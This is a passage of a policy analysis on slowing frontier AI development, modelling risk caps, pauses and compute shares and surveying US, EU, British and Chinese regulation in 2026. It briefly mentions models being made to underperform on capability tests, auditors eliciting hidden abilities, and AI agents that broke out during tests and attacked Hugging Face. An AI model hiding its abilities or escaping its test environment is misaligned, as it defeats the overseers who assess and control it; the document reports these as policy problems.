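Amodei's remaining principle is to regulate the pace of AI development by blocking models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding safeguards. He prefers this to a cap on compute, but would let an agency set the thresholds and suggests no values. The limit that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose would work similarly. UA.News points out that OpenAI explains neither the government's role nor what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's proposed measure, perplexity, can rank models against one another, but the limit is supposed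 to apply to how far a model outperforms people.

The think tank IFP would base its thresholds on automated AI research. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move compute and staff into other work, such as running existing models and building new applications.

*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, instead proposes defining the limit by how long a skilled team would need to build dangerous AI if it broke the rules. Inspectors would then at least know how quickly they had to detect a violation, but estimating that time would require the kind of forecast that experts already disagree about.

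Any capability limit gives companies a reason to make their models do badly on tests. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect this by giving a model extra training on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden abilities.

The group's fourth option is a cap on risk. Outside assessors with full access to each company would estimate the chance that its work causes an existential catastrophe in the coming period. The government would set a maximum, such as 1 percent per company per month. The AI Futures Project considers this the best of the four if the government can run it well. A company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety, and would have a reason to choose a safer design even if it was a tenth as efficient.

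However, the estimates would depend on judgment. Companies would press the assessors for low figures, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. METR, which already has access to some companies, gives no such estimate in its risk report. A cap of 1 percent a month is also extremely loose by ordinary standards; American aviation rules, for example, limit catastrophic failures to one in a billion flight hours.

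### How much safety research a risk cap requires

A government that caps monthly risk and also wants to stay ahead of a rival can delay AI by only a certain number of months. Gan calculates when a government can meet both limits.

The model uses the AI Futures Project's estimates of 18 months between automated coding and AI that outperforms top experts, and a 75 percent chance of losing control of AI if development proceeds at full speed. The government can delay development by up to 12 months.

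The hazard is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes, given that it has not happened yet:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

F is capability, which rises from 0 to 1 over the period. The state hazard, h, comes from operating a model of that capability, and the step hazard, k, comes from each advance. S is safety knowledge, everything researchers have learned about controlling AI, measured by the protection it gives. Each increase of about 0.7 in S halves the hazard of the current model and of every later one.

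Safety knowledge grows each month by

a × 0.0861 × y

The factor y depends on how much compute goes into safety research. It equals 1 at the usual share, which Gan assumes is 5 percent. Putting all compute into safety raises y only to about 2.74, because returns diminish. The other factor, a, is the productivity of safety research relative to Gan's fitted value. Its true value is unknown, but when a is 1, a month of research at the usual share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

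Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. The hazard therefore has to fall about 57-fold. The fastest possible way is to devote all compute to safety:

- Knowledge needed: ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05
- Fastest learning when a is 1: 0.0861 × 2.74 ≈ 0.236 a month
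- Minimum time: 4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months

The government has 30 months: 18 months of development at full speed plus the 12 months of delay. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, the minimum time it takes doubles from 17.2 months to 34.4. The research can fit within 30 months only if its productivity is at least 17.2/30, or about 0.57, of the assumed level. Below that, the government must break one of its promises, whatever order the lab does the work in. These times are minimums because the lab also needs compute for development.

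### Learn, then replay

Gan's answer is a schedule called "learn, then replay". The lab stops development for a year and puts all its compute into safety research. It then develops its models exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

The schedule depends on the lab's compute growing. Gan assumes it doubles every six months, so after a year the lab has four times as much. Development that would have needed half the lab's compute now needs only an eighth, leaving seven eighths for safety research. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 times the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69 times that value, Gan can neither offer a schedule that works nor prove that none exists.

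At a productivity of 0.69, the schedule leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe. Gan compares this with the 75 percent chance at full speed, but that figure assumes the fitted productivity, at which the schedule would leave a 2 percent chance.

Customers would get no service for 30 months. Gan puts the loss at 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. The figure is this low only because services become much more valuable towards the end of the five years; over the first two years, customers would lose all of that value. It is also hard to see how a company with no revenue could quadruple its compute in a year, so a government that wanted this schedule would probably have to pay for it.

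The loss of services shrinks quickly if the government can be confident that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value. The slowdown that gives up the least then has 7.5 months of learning, after which 39 percent of compute serves customers. It loses 4.1 percent of the value of services over five years, but still about half of the value in the first two, and leaves an 8 percent risk. Better evidence on how well safety research works could therefore reduce the five-year loss by more than two thirds.

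### An early month or a late one

Gan also calculates what a month's pause is worth at different times. During a pause, safety researchers learn something that reduces every later hazard, but the current model stays dangerous. The saving is

monthly learning × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

The remaining hazard is the sum of all future monthly hazards. At full speed it starts at 1.386, which corresponds to the 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the usual share of safety research, the first month of a pause reduces the remaining hazard by 0.0861 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 72 percent.

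The saving from pausing falls to zero by month 15.9, and after that pausing does more harm than good. By then the remaining hazard has fallen to about 0.93, so there is less left to prevent, and a month of waiting is about 35 times as dangerous as at the start. If the lab also moves its research compute into safety during the pause, the saving starts at 0.255 and lasts until month 16.7.

This seems to contradict *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom prefers a late pause. The AI Futures Project also cares most about slowing down late, when smarter AI can help with safety work. Gan tests their reasoning with a 12-month pause that moves research compute into safety. The table shows the results in three cases: safety research becomes more productive as models improve, some of what researchers learn from early models stops applying to later ones, or both.

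| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts at once | Risk at the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times higher | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Unchanged | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times higher | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting helps noticeably only when both happen, and even then the gain is about three percentage points. Bostrom, however, assumes a much larger jump, with safety research becoming more than ten times as productive once researchers can study the finished system. The dispute is therefore about how much researchers can learn from weaker models. Amodei's comparison of 2023 models to bacteria is a reason to side with Bostrom. The two pieces of advice are also more similar than they look, because Gan's "early" month comes after AI has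 automated coding, when the AI Futures Project would already want to slow down sharply.

### Comparing the rules in one model

Gan runs the AI Futures Project's options through the same model, adjusting each to delay AI by a year. The next table shows how many percentage points each option takes off the 75 percent risk. The last column gives the range across ten sets of assumptions about safety research, including some in which the research is much weaker or danger continues after the 18 months.

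| Rule | Main scenario | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum compute shares | 59 | 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 55 | 21 to 68 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12 | 6 to 17 |
| Monthly risk cap | 11 | −24 to 74 |
| Lag on research models | 7 | −12 to 36 |

The risk cap, which the AI Futures Project prefers, does badly in a model built on the group's own numbers, and in some versions it makes catastrophe more likely. In these runs, the lab slows down only when the hazard reaches the cap, and the hazard then stays near the cap for months while the total risk grows. A hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months allows a total risk of up to 77 percent.

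This criticism applies mainly to how the simulated lab complies with the cap. "Learn, then replay" meets the same cap and leaves a risk of only 2 percent at the fitted productivity, because the lab does its safety research before the danger arrives. A government could encourage early safety research by combining the cap with a minimum share for safety research, or by limiting the total risk over the whole period instead of the risk in each month.

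Moving compute from customers to safety research, without slowing development, cuts the risk by 29 points in the main scenario. A government that feared losing its lead could start there. But if safety research achieved nothing, this would not reduce the risk, and some forms of slowing down would increase it because the world would spend longer with dangerous models. Minimum shares would raise the risk by 5 points, and the lag would raise it by 17.

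### What the numbers rest on

The 18 months, the 75 percent and the 12 months of delay are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and the group offered the first two only as an example. The fitted productivity comes from another of its judgments, that good regulation could reduce the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research would have to be to achieve it. Nobody knows whether the true productivity is near the fitted value, so the finding that both promises fail below 0.57 doesn't show whether they would fail in practice.

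Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reran the model with starting risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, and the limits of 0.57 and 0.69 did not change, because the ceiling falls in proportion to the starting risk. With a 10 percent risk, the ceiling is 0.0037 a month instead of 0.0492.

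Someone who thought the risk was 10 percent might accept the original ceiling. By the same formula, the minimum learning time would then be about 6 months, and a productivity of 0.21 would satisfy the necessary condition. Keeping both promises is hard mainly for a government that wants a very large reduction in risk, whatever the starting level.

If development at full speed took 36 months instead of 18, it would leave more time to learn, and the lower limit on productivity would fall to 0.50. But "learn, then replay" would reduce services over five years by 43 percent, because customers would get nothing for four years.

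The model also leaves out much of what makes a slowdown difficult. The lab always obeys the rule. The rival is only a fixed deadline, so it can't steal a model, speed up or agree to slow down too. The lab's compute grows at the same rate under every rule, but a real company might respond by buying more chips. Under Gan's version of the minimum shares, capability research falls from 50 to 7.7 percent of compute, so a company could restore its research speed with 6.5 times as many chips. A government that set only percentages would also have to monitor the company's total compute.

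Gan also assumes that the danger of an advance depends on its size, not its speed. After a pause, a lab with extra compute can therefore spend less time exposed to danger by rushing through the later stages. The overhang argument, by contrast, treats such a rush as the main danger of a pause. If fast advances are more dangerous than slow ones of the same size, Gan's early pauses would look worse unless the lab returned to its normal pace afterward.

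### Enforcement, evasion and endings

The proposals differ in what inspectors would find hardest to check, how a company might get round them, and how they end.

| Instrument | Hardest thing to check | Way round it | Main cost | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Whether any chips are improving models | Preparing data for later training | No new frontier models | A more lasting rule replaces it |
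| Minimum compute shares | Whether safety research is really about safety | Mislabelling research, or buying more chips | Slower progress and some lost secrets | The government adjusts the shares |
| Lag or waiting period | Which model is doing AI research | Describing research as other work | Slower research, mostly when progress is fast | The wait ends for each model, but the rule continues |
| Capability thresholds | What a model can really do | Hiding abilities in tests | Depends on thresholds that nobody has set | Evidence of safeguards opens the next level |
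| Monthly risk cap | The risk itself | Putting pressure on assessors | Expensive assessments and safeguards | It stops mattering once work is safe enough |
| Inference-only chips | Existing and hidden training chips | Small training runs with better algorithms | About ten years without new frontier models | It expires, and chipmakers change production again |

The AI Futures Project thinks auditors with full access would be enough to enforce its compute rules within one country, and that harsh penalties and whistleblower protections might be enough without auditors. It believes the American government could start almost immediately, though it recommends trials first. Gan notes that inspectors can tell training from inference, which makes enforcement easier.

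Countries have more ways to cheat than companies do, since a government can tamper with chips inside its own data centres. An international agreement would therefore need equipment that inspectors could trust, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. It would also have to deal with undeclared chips. Fithian concedes that the tools for checking chips are still in development and may take time to become reliable. The ten-year plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause if each can verify that the other has. Holliday thinks political will may be the hardest part.

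A long agreement also leaves more unused compute behind if it collapses. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project imagines the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to deal with this danger. Inference-only chips would also reduce the danger. After ten years, most of the world's chips would be unsuitable for training, so development would probably resume slowly while factories produced others. The same delay would be a serious drawback if researchers solved the safety problems in the third year.

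## How governments have weighed speed against safety

By early December 2026 the United States, the European Union, Britain and China had all considered new rules for AI, but none had ordered companies to slow down. Officials mostly judge such rules by four tests, which differ in how they handle a small chance of a very large loss.

### Four policy tests

Cost-benefit analysis multiplies each possible loss by its probability. Suppose a safety rule costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would cost $10 trillion. If that chance is one in 1,000 without the rule, the rule prevents an expected loss of $5 billion a year and is well worth its cost. If the chance is one in 100,000, the rule prevents an expected loss of only $50 million a year, far less than it costs.

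Nobody can say which figure is closer for AI. In such cases, Circular A-4, the American guidance on cost-benefit analysis, suggests that officials work out how likely the loss would have to be for the rule to break even, which here is one in 5,000 a year, and then ask whether the real likelihood could plausibly be higher. The Department of Homeland Security has used this method for rules against terrorism, because it can't estimate the odds of an attack either.

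The precautionary principle lowers the standard of proof for acting against a risk. Under the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against damage that could be serious or irreversible. A small chance of disaster can then justify action, but the principle does not specify a minimum probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that precautions carry risks of their own. Banning a technology might delay a cure, so a strict version of the principle would forbid both the technology and the ban. European Commission guidance from 2000 avoids this problem by requiring officials to weigh costs and to review measures as evidence arrives. It also lets officials require the producer to supply the evidence.

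European courts apply a third test, proportionality. A measure must be able to achieve its aim, go no further than necessary, and not impose an excessive burden. A very large potential loss helps justify a heavy measure, but the test is mainly a comparison between measures. A pause would fail the test if compulsory testing protected people equally well, which is disputed.

Under the fourth test, national competitiveness, falling behind a rival is a loss in itself. This test can also make a safety rule look nearly useless, because the rival might cause the same disaster anyway. If the rule in the example cut the risk by only 5 percent instead of 50 because of danger from abroad, the break-even chance would rise from one in 5,000 to one in 500. That argument is much weaker if the rival would slow down too.

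Governments have been more willing to estimate the cost of AI rules than the risk of catastrophe. The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, estimated that compliance would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000. It gave no probability of a catastrophe, and it came out before ChatGPT. Britain's National Risk Register scores dangers such as pandemics for likelihood and impact, but the 2023 edition listed AI as a "chronic" risk without a score. Asked in a parliamentary question how adequate the government's risk modelling was, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, described the work of the AI Security Institute in his reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026). His officials could calculate how likely a catastrophe would have to be for safety measures to be worth their cost, even without knowing the actual probability.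 They would then have to state how much risk they were prepared to accept.

### The United States: a voluntary accord

In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before their release. After the summer's incidents he might have made it compulsory. He instead signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that commits the companies to four layers of checks:

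- controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for attempts to hack other systems
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and has problems fixed

The accord covers training as well as release, so in principle it would apply to a model that a company never released. But Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism and doesn't appear to bind the rest of the industry. Trump called the approach "tremendous self-policing".

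The Trump administration's main reason for not slowing AI development is competitiveness. Trump doesn't want to hold the industry back while America is racing China, and Vice President JD Vance prefers working with AI companies to regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). The government has not applied this reasoning consistently. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China, but the sales would have shortened the lead that officials cite as a reason not to slow down.

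On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vance and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The force has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), on the conservative site RedState, says the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. The government had already chosen voluntary measures before it asked for the study.

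The force and the six companies met on 3 December and agreed on the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it will put its controls in place. By 31 January, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee. The White House also repeated its view that recent discoveries by AI companies that affect cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat". That may well be right, but responses that take a long time to carry out have to begin before a threat is immediate.

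Trump and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), say they will enforce existing laws strictly. The FTC is investigating several AI companies, and officials are considering how existing liability law could apply to them. Liability can discourage ordinary carelessness, but someone has to suffer harm before anyone can sue. It also works poorly for very large losses, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A company worth $1 trillion that might cause $10 trillion of damage stands to lose only a tenth of that amount.

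### State laws, and the attempts to override them

California nearly enacted a much stricter law, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training a model, developers would have needed a safety plan and a way to shut the model down. They could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage.

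Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill covered models based on their size, whether or not they were used in risky settings. He said this might give people false confidence about smaller models. He also wanted any law to rest on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which he thought this bill lacked.

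Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't let the state block a model. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same threshold as SB 53, 10²⁶ training operations, but gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. Under SB 813, as introduced in California in 2025, state-approved private bodies would have certified AI systems, and a developer with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. To get that defence, the developer would have had to satisfy the certifier in advance, but people harmed later would have found it harder to win in court.

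The technology industry would prefer one national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate rests on the group's own assumptions and covers only the federal budget, not the harm that state laws might prevent.

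Congress has so far refused to block state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on them from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts how the administration then tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC sought comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws.

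The pressure may have had some effect even without a ruling. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law in May, before any court had decided the lawsuits xAI and the Justice Department had brought against it. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many of the safety and testing requirements.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a compromise that became the FRONTIER Act in July. The draft would regulate developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and bar states for three years from adding duties on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia objected, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). If capability doubled every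 four months, it would grow 512-fold in three years, and if it doubled every seven months, it would grow about 35-fold.

Trahan has since rewritten the bill so that it would override only state laws with weaker requirements, and has added disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association wants a similar division, with the federal government responsible for national and international risks and states for the uses of AI they already oversee.

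Democrats won both houses in November, and more than half of voters in one exit poll said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. Lau and colleagues put the new majorities at at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Both fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, so a binding federal law would probably still need Trump's signature.

### The European Union: new powers and later deadlines

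Companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe have had duties under the AI Act since August 2025. Those with the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting their sale, and fining companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

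Three weeks later, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The summer's agent attacks then gave the office a harder case. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called them the first test of enforcement, and Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) found that lawyers disagreed about whether the act covered them. The act exempts research, and the agents were taking part in tests when they broke out.

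Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed people who think the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. They expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, five to six months after the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies. If the research exemption holds, Europe's strongest powers over frontier AI would not cover internal research, where the worst known incident took place.

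While the Commission gained these powers, the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit. These uses require human oversight, documentation and risk management. The requirements were due to apply from August 2026, and from August 2027 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

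The best argument for the delay was that companies did not know what compliance required. The bodies writing the technical standards were late, and several countries had not yet chosen a regulator. A company that guessed might spend heavily on the wrong system, the kind of sunk cost that makes waiting worthwhile. Supporters also wanted to reduce the burden on European firms after Mario Draghi's 2024 report on the EU's weak competitiveness.

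Opponents, including many civil-society groups, replied that a delay would leave people without protection from systems already in use for longer, and would leave companies that had prepared on time worse off than those that had not. One postponement can also lead to another. Opponents could answer the competitiveness argument by pointing out that clear rules help buyers trust a product.

The Commission originally proposed that high-risk duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the present dates. Legislators chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan for but mean that the duties will apply even if the standards are not ready. The proposal would also have given the Commission some control over when the duties began, which is a good reason to prefer fixed dates.

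The same package banned AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about four months after the package became law. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of turnover, more than twice the rate for breaching the rules on general-purpose models. Legislators can move quickly when the harm is visible and almost nobody defends the product, but neither condition holds for a catastrophe that has not happened.

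### Britain: money and testing, but no frontier law

On 4 September 2026, in a letter on the UK Parliament website, the chair of the Commons science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough after the Hugging Face attack. The British government's AI update three days later contained no bill on frontier AI. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator.

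According to Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, the UK government was struggling in October to agree on how far the rules should go. That month, ministers added a clause to a cyber security bill. The clause would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, according to Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*. Inspections would help the government find dangers but would not necessarily enable it to stop them.

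In November the Commons business committee asked for both speed and safety. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* summarises its report, which recommends a regulator able to pause high-risk training, block a model's deployment and suspend services. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it. Under the committee's proposal, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, the AI Security Institute would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the result. This sensibly separates the factual part of "safe enough" from the value judgment. The committee also argues that safety need not come at the expense of growth, because small firms will adopt AI more confidently if they know someone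 has checked it.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, told MPs on 30 November that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point", relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes the institute's conclusion that AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to control them, which the institute called "highly uncertain". The institute also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. Burnham saw this lack of evidence as a reason to act, whereas officials in Washington had been reassured that there was no immediate threat.

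Burnham's actions were milder than his warning. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announced a cabinet committee on AI and a plan to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It also invited companies to let the institute test their models. The Budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI and strengthening cyber defences, and HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists £165 million for protection against biological threats. Britain is therefore building its capacity for testing and defence, and leaving restrictions to an international agreement. But Burnham conceded that the world could not wait for the G20 summit in November 2027, and the business committee warned that international talks must not delay safeguards at home.

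### China: many rules, but no general law

China has regulated AI one type of service at a time, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. Before a company offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion, it has to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithms. This makes the company partly responsible for showing that its product is safe, although much of what officials look for is forbidden political content. The rules don't cover systems that the public can't use, such as a model that a company keeps for its own research.

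China's government work plans for 2023 and 2024 listed a general AI law, but it has yet to appear. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 an official at the national planning agency said China would speed up a "fundamental and comprehensive" law, along with safety standards for the whole life of an AI system. Three days later the legislature approved an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) lists the laws adopted at that session, and none is about AI.

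China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance for judges in September that sets out three principles: putting people first, encouraging innovation, and maintaining a minimum standard of safety. Greenberg Traurig's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains that a company is normally liable only if it was at fault, and that records of its safeguards will help its defence. Defective physical products are an exception. Mondaq's *China's Supreme Court Issues Landmark Judicial Rules On AI* notes that courts deciding whether such a product is unreasonably dangerous will consider how far it can learn by itself and how much control the user has. As in America, the courts can act only after something has gone wrong.

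### Proof, reversal and timing

| Approach | Who has to show what | How it can be undone |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Companies check themselves and hire an auditor | A company can stop complying |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Companies publish plans and report incidents; the state has to prove a breach | The state can repeal them, or Congress can override them |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Companies assess and reduce risks; the Commission has to prove a breach | New EU legislation |
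| British voluntary testing | No company has a legal duty to show that a frontier model is safe | Ministers or companies can end it |
| Chinese service rules | Companies assess and register certain services before launch | Regulators can amend them |

None of these governments requires developers to prove that a frontier model is safe before training or releasing it, as drug companies must before selling a medicine. The EU comes closest for frontier risks. Shifting the whole burden of proof to developers would require an agreed measure of "safe enough", which doesn't exist yet.

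The accord is easy to reverse, which counts in its favour but also lets a company drop its pledge when a rival is close behind. Laws are harder to abandon, though the Omnibus and Colorado's rewrite show that legislators can change one before its main duties begin. Governments can't reverse the release of a model that people have already copied, and the British committee lists this among its ten gaps.

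The next table compares each measure's start date with the pace of AI. The last two columns show how much the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow between the measure's date and its start, if that length doubled every four or every seven months.

| Measure | Signed or became law | Starts | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
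| White House accord, minimum standards | September 2026 | End of January 2027 | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | About 8 times | About 3 times |
| EU enforcement for general-purpose models | August 2024 | August 2026 | 64 times | 11 times |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | August 2024 | December 2027 | About 1,000 times | About 50 times |

The long wait in the last row is less serious than it looks, because an unfair hiring system doesn't become more unfair when other models can work for longer, and a rule that requires human oversight will still make sense in 2027. Long waits are a bigger problem for rules about frontier capabilities. The quickest measures also require the least, since a company can publish a plan or hire an auditor in a few months.

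### Whether scenarios influenced these decisions

Governments publicly justified these decisions by citing incidents, costs, rivals and the advice of technical experts, and seldom cited scenarios. British departments may have used the government's AI scenarios internally, but Burnham's case in November relied on the institute's judgment about current trends.

Vance is probably the best-known senior official to have read an AI storyline. In May 2025 he told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Sixteen months later he was defending the voluntary accord. The storyline may have made him take the danger more seriously, but he adopted the view of the president in its race ending more readily than that of its safety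 team.

Scenario work has a clearer record in fields where officials have tied it to a decision. London's long-term flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, tests defences against several rates of sea-level rise and delays the choice of a new barrier until planners know more. A review after ten years brought forward the deadline for raising some riverside defences by 15 years, to 2050. The Federal Reserve goes further by requiring large American banks to act on its scenario, even if their directors find it implausible. Each year it publishes a scenario of a severe recession, calculates each bank's losses, and uses them to set how much capital the bank must hold.
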